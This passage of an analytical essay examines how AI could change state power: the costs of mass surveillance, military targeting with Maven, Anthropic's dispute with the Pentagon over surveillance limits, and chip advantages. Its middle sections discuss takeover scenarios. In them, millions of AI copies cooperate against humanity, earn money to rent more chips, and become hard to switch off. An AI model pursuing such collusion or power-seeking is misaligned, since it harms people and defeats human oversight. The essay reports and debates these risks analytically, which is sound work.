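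An AI would have to read 200 billion tokens a day. The best models cost $40 per million output tokens in November 2026, and companies charge less for text a model reads than for text it writes, so the reading would cost less than $8 million a day. The human analysts would cost $390 million a day, at $300 each. A weaker model might be good enough. GPT-5 cost $10 per million tokens in October 2025. If the price of a model of that quality fell 13-fold in a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, the reading would cost about $150,000 a day by October 2026.

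Many messages are ambiguous without context. "The parcel arrives on Tuesday" could refer to a bomb or a birthday present. If the AI read each message along with the previous 19 in the conversation, the weaker model would cost about $3 million a day, which a large agency could still afford.

But reading is only part of an analyst's job. If the AI wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it produces ten million false leads a day. If 1,000 of the billion messages matter and the AI finds 900 of them, only one flagged message in about 11,000 is a real lead. If a person needs ten minutes to check each flagged message, the agency needs about 210,000 analysts on duty for that alone.

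A second AI could check the flags first. If it also wrongly passed 1% of the harmless messages it checked, and its mistakes were unrelated to the first AI's, 100,000 false leads a day would remain, enough work for about 2,100 analysts. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real number would be higher. To get down to 1,000 false leads a day, the whole system could wrongly flag only one harmless message in a million.

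A government that only wants to frighten its critics has less need to check whether the AI flagged the right people. It can question or fire everyone flagged, and the mistakes may make other people more careful about what they write. False alarms therefore limit surveillance mainly in countries where officials need evidence before they act.

### How agencies use AI now

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Keeping up would take about 21,000 analysts if a year in that estimate means 250 working days, and about 31,000 if it means 365.

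The US military's Maven Smart System uses AI to mark possible targets in satellite and drone images, shows them on one map with other information, and helps officers choose a weapon. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that an army team of about 20 people using Maven performed as well as an Iraq War targeting team of more than 2,000.

Much of this gain, equal to the work of 99 extra people for each officer, may have come from connecting databases rather than from AI. Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, recalled that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Software that did all the gathering could make each person up to 33 times as productive without any AI. The comparison is also between 20 people in an exercise and 2,000 fighting a war. Hvylya cites a former leader of Maven's development on a different job, planning an operation as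 large as the Iraq War, for which he said Maven cut the staff needed to a tenth.

According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. People still review the targets the AI marks, but Probasco reports that army leaders hope to choose or dismiss 1,000 targets in an hour. If 20 people divided those decisions equally, each would have an average of 72 seconds per target.

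The director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that the time between an object appearing and being detected as a potential target had fallen by 80% (Defense One, 2025). The agency also distributes reports labeled as untouched by humans, according to Station HYPO.

Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA expects to have "AI co-workers" in all its analysis software within two years. The CIA's deputy director said people would still make the important decisions, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The agency had tested 300 AI projects in the previous year. These statements cover speed and volume but not accuracy, so outsiders can't tell how much checking the AI's work needs.

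### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

AI's ability to read records in bulk also threatens citizens' privacy from their own government. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, points out that the US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could assemble these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If an investigator needed a week per person, compiling files on the roughly 260 million American adults would take more than five million investigators a year. The shortage of investigators has protected people from surveillance that the law allows.

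The statement explained why Anthropic would not let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic also refused to allow Claude in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. Amodei wrote that current AI was too unreliable to control such weapons, but he did not rule them out permanently. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

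On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The government had previously kept this label for foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged it in two courts, with opposite results so far:

- **California, August 27.** Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports.
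- **Washington, September 25.** An appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different law, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. Two days later the court had not decided, though Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected it to grant the request.

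OpenAI also works with the Pentagon and says its contracts ban mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Congress should set the limits on surveillance. Contracts offer weaker protection because a company can change its terms, or the government can switch to another supplier.

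### An AI population as large as a nation's

The Pentagon dispute was about what people may tell AI to do. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky considers AIs that work together against people. The several hundred million copies of the first human-level AI he describes would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one, and would equal 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

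Karnofsky argues that a huge population of AI copies could be dangerous even if no copy were smarter than people. Each might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, engineer or trader. Together they could earn money to rent more chips, and find ways to run more copies on each chip. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. People on Earth would have good reason to worry, even though the attackers could not physically touch anything there.

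Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses, whose ability and speed would make it dangerous even if it had only 5 million. He would have a national security adviser ask what the country wants, whether terrorists or a dictator could use it, and what it would do to jobs and wealth even if it were peaceful. He rejects the idea that AI will inevitably seek power, and treats whether it would choose to as the main uncertainty.

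The comparison with a country understates the danger because all 50 million copies could work on a single goal. In a real country of that size, many people are children or retired, and many others grow food or care for the sick. But the comparison also overstates the danger, because a real country has land, factories and an army, while the copies start with only what people let them control.

AI workers also need data centres and electricity. Running 50 million worker-equivalents of 2025 quality would take about 4 gigawatts, by the method used earlier for OpenAI's hardware, which is roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. A government could cut off that supply, and a foreign enemy could bomb the buildings. Karnofsky agrees that this would make it harder for AIs to defeat people, but doubts it would stop them. People would also have to recognise the danger in time and be willing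 to switch off systems that their hospitals and banks might rely on.

Rival AI systems could also keep one another in check, as rival armies do. Karnofsky replies that this would not help if the AIs cooperated against people. That is a strong assumption for models from competing companies, though less so for copies of a single model. Amodei worries that even if every AI obeys its owner, the country with the best AI could use it to build a better one, and its rivals might never catch up. If they did catch up, each government could still use its AI against its own citizens.

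Weapons and robots also take time to build. Suppose a million AI engineers design a better drone in an hour, but the only suitable factory makes 1,000 drones a day. Making a million of them would still take almost three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the AI Futures Project, agrees in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that production would probably be more of a bottleneck than teaching AI to control robots. But he thinks a rich company could convert car factories to make robots, and AI could guide unskilled workers through their phones.

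Kokotajlo suggests that a robot economy could eventually double in size every few weeks, because grass can. Grass shows that such growth is physically possible, but a robot economy would also have to mine metals and make computer chips. The speed at which countries have converted factories in wartime would be a better guide to the first few years, since those countries had plenty of workers but still had to wait for machines and materials.

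Nuclear weapons might deter a country from using its AI to conquer others. Amodei isn't confident of this, partly because AI might find ways to weaken a rival's nuclear forces. He also thinks surveillance and propaganda might be enough to take over a country without giving its defenders a clear moment to respond.

### Ruling without many people's help

Amodei writes that dictators need people to carry out their orders, and that there is often a limit to how cruel those people will be. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. AI workers that obeyed every order would remove this limit. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that one person or a small group could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

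Surveillance takes many people too. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens. At that ratio, the United States would need about 1.9 million. If AI could do most of the reading and filing, a government could watch its citizens that closely with far fewer employees.

A smaller staff also makes an illegal programme easier to hide. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1% chance of exposing it. Exposure is almost certain with 2,000 people, but the chance falls to 18% with 20, as in the Maven exercise. If AI did the rest of the work, it might leave records, but a court could inspect them only if someone outside the programme knew to ask for them.

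Rulers would probably stop depending on office workers before they stopped depending on soldiers, because AI can already do some office work and capable robots are still scarce. Until such robots are common, a government would still need people willing to make arrests and guard its data centres.

An AI could also refuse an order, if its developer trained it to. In the Pentagon case, the appeals court accepted that the department had reason to fear Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. Unlike a million soldiers, who can each decide whether to obey, a million copies of one model would probably nearly all make the same decision, and its developer would have more influence over that decision than anyone else.

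Kokotajlo says that if one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three models, about ten minds will "get to decide almost everything". People have not agreed on who should choose those minds' values, and developers don't yet know how to give a model chosen values reliably. His argument depends on AI taking over most important decisions. If officials kept making those decisions and used several models only for advice, they could compare the models' answers and reject them all.

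Others hope wide access to AI will spread its power instead of concentrating it. A newspaper with ten reporters could use AI to read every contract its government signs. A small country could afford the kind of analysis that only large intelligence agencies can do now, and people accused of a crime could have AI check all the evidence against them. Kokotajlo himself thinks early regulation and coordination might lead to a "distributed takeoff", with AI development spread far beyond a few big projects.

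Governments and citizens can have unequal power even when they use the same model. Suppose a government runs 10 million copies and each of 100 million citizens runs one. The citizens have ten times as many copies, but they use them for separate tasks such as booking holidays and checking homework, while the government can use all of its copies for one purpose. The government can also arrest people and demand their records. Citizens who use AI on someone else's servers could lose access when they need it most. Wide access would therefore protect people best where independent courts and newspapers already exist and can act on what the AI finds.

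Wide access would also give terrorists and criminals more help. Amodei considers this most dangerous in biology, where an attack can spread quickly and defenders need time to organise a response.

### Speed and number in cyber defence

More copies let a government watch more places for longer. Faster copies let it act before people can react. Defending computers requires both.

Suppose a ministry has 50,000 computers, and one AI copy working at human speed can watch 100 of them. With 500 copies, the ministry can watch all of them day and night. The same coverage would take about 2,200 employees working ordinary hours. With only 50 copies, 45,000 computers would be unwatched, and an intruder could enter through any of them no matter how fast the copies were.

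Suppose an attacker's AI gets into the ministry's network and needs three minutes to copy its files. A guard working at human speed needs 20 minutes to understand the alarm and block the account. Having 10,000 guards instead of 500 would not help, because each would need the same 20 minutes. A guard working 20 times as fast would block the account after one minute. If it had to wait for an official's approval, the attacker would probably finish first.

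An AI's mistakes can do more harm when it acts alone. If a ministry's employees log in 200,000 times a day and the AI wrongly blocks 1% of these attempts, it locks them out 2,000 times. This wastes time, but in air defence, an AI that acts on a false alarm could kill people or start a war before any leader hears about it. A government can delay the AI's response to give people time to check, but it then loses some of the speed it gained by using AI.

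The ministry can also use its copies to search its own software for flaws before an attack. This head start matters because the ministry has to find and repair every flaw, while an attacker needs only one. Amodei reports that AI has already led large-scale cyberattacks, including espionage for governments. But he is more hopeful about defending against cyberattacks than against biological ones, and thinks cyber defence might keep up with attackers if governments invest enough.

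### How a lead in chips becomes a lead in workers

A country can add AI workers as fast as it can get chips and electricity for them. In *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), the agency's director says the CIA cannot wait for a risk-free approach. A government that takes this view has good reason to want more chips than its rivals.

A lead in chips may also last longer than a lead in models, because a thief can copy a model in hours but still needs chips to run it. Kokotajlo says that security staff at leading AI companies assume China has already penetrated their systems and could take what it wanted. Suppose one country has 10 million H100-equivalents and another has 2 million. If the second country steals the first's best model, its copies can be just as good and as fast, but the first country can still run five times as many. If the second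 country then halves the computing power each copy needs, the gap narrows to 2.5 times until the first country learns the same method.

Five times as many AI workers would help more with some jobs than with others. They could read almost five times as many intercepted messages, but in weapons research they would make progress only about 2.2 times as fast if the parallelisation exponent is 0.5.

For these reasons, Amodei calls chips and the machines that make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and wants democracies to stop selling them to China. He believes China is several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in large numbers, and that those years are likely to be decisive. Supporters of the sales argue that they spread American technology around the world. Amodei compares the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company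 made the casings. His company competes with Chinese AI developers, so it would gain from a ban.

Counting a country's chips does not show how many AI workers its government controls. Private companies own most American AI chips and use them to serve customers around the world. They also build data centres abroad, and Amodei warns that the governments there could seize them. During its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to make the company remove its restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government direct private industry for national defence. In a war, a government might use such powers to take over much of the country's AI workforce, but the companies' customers would lose those workers.
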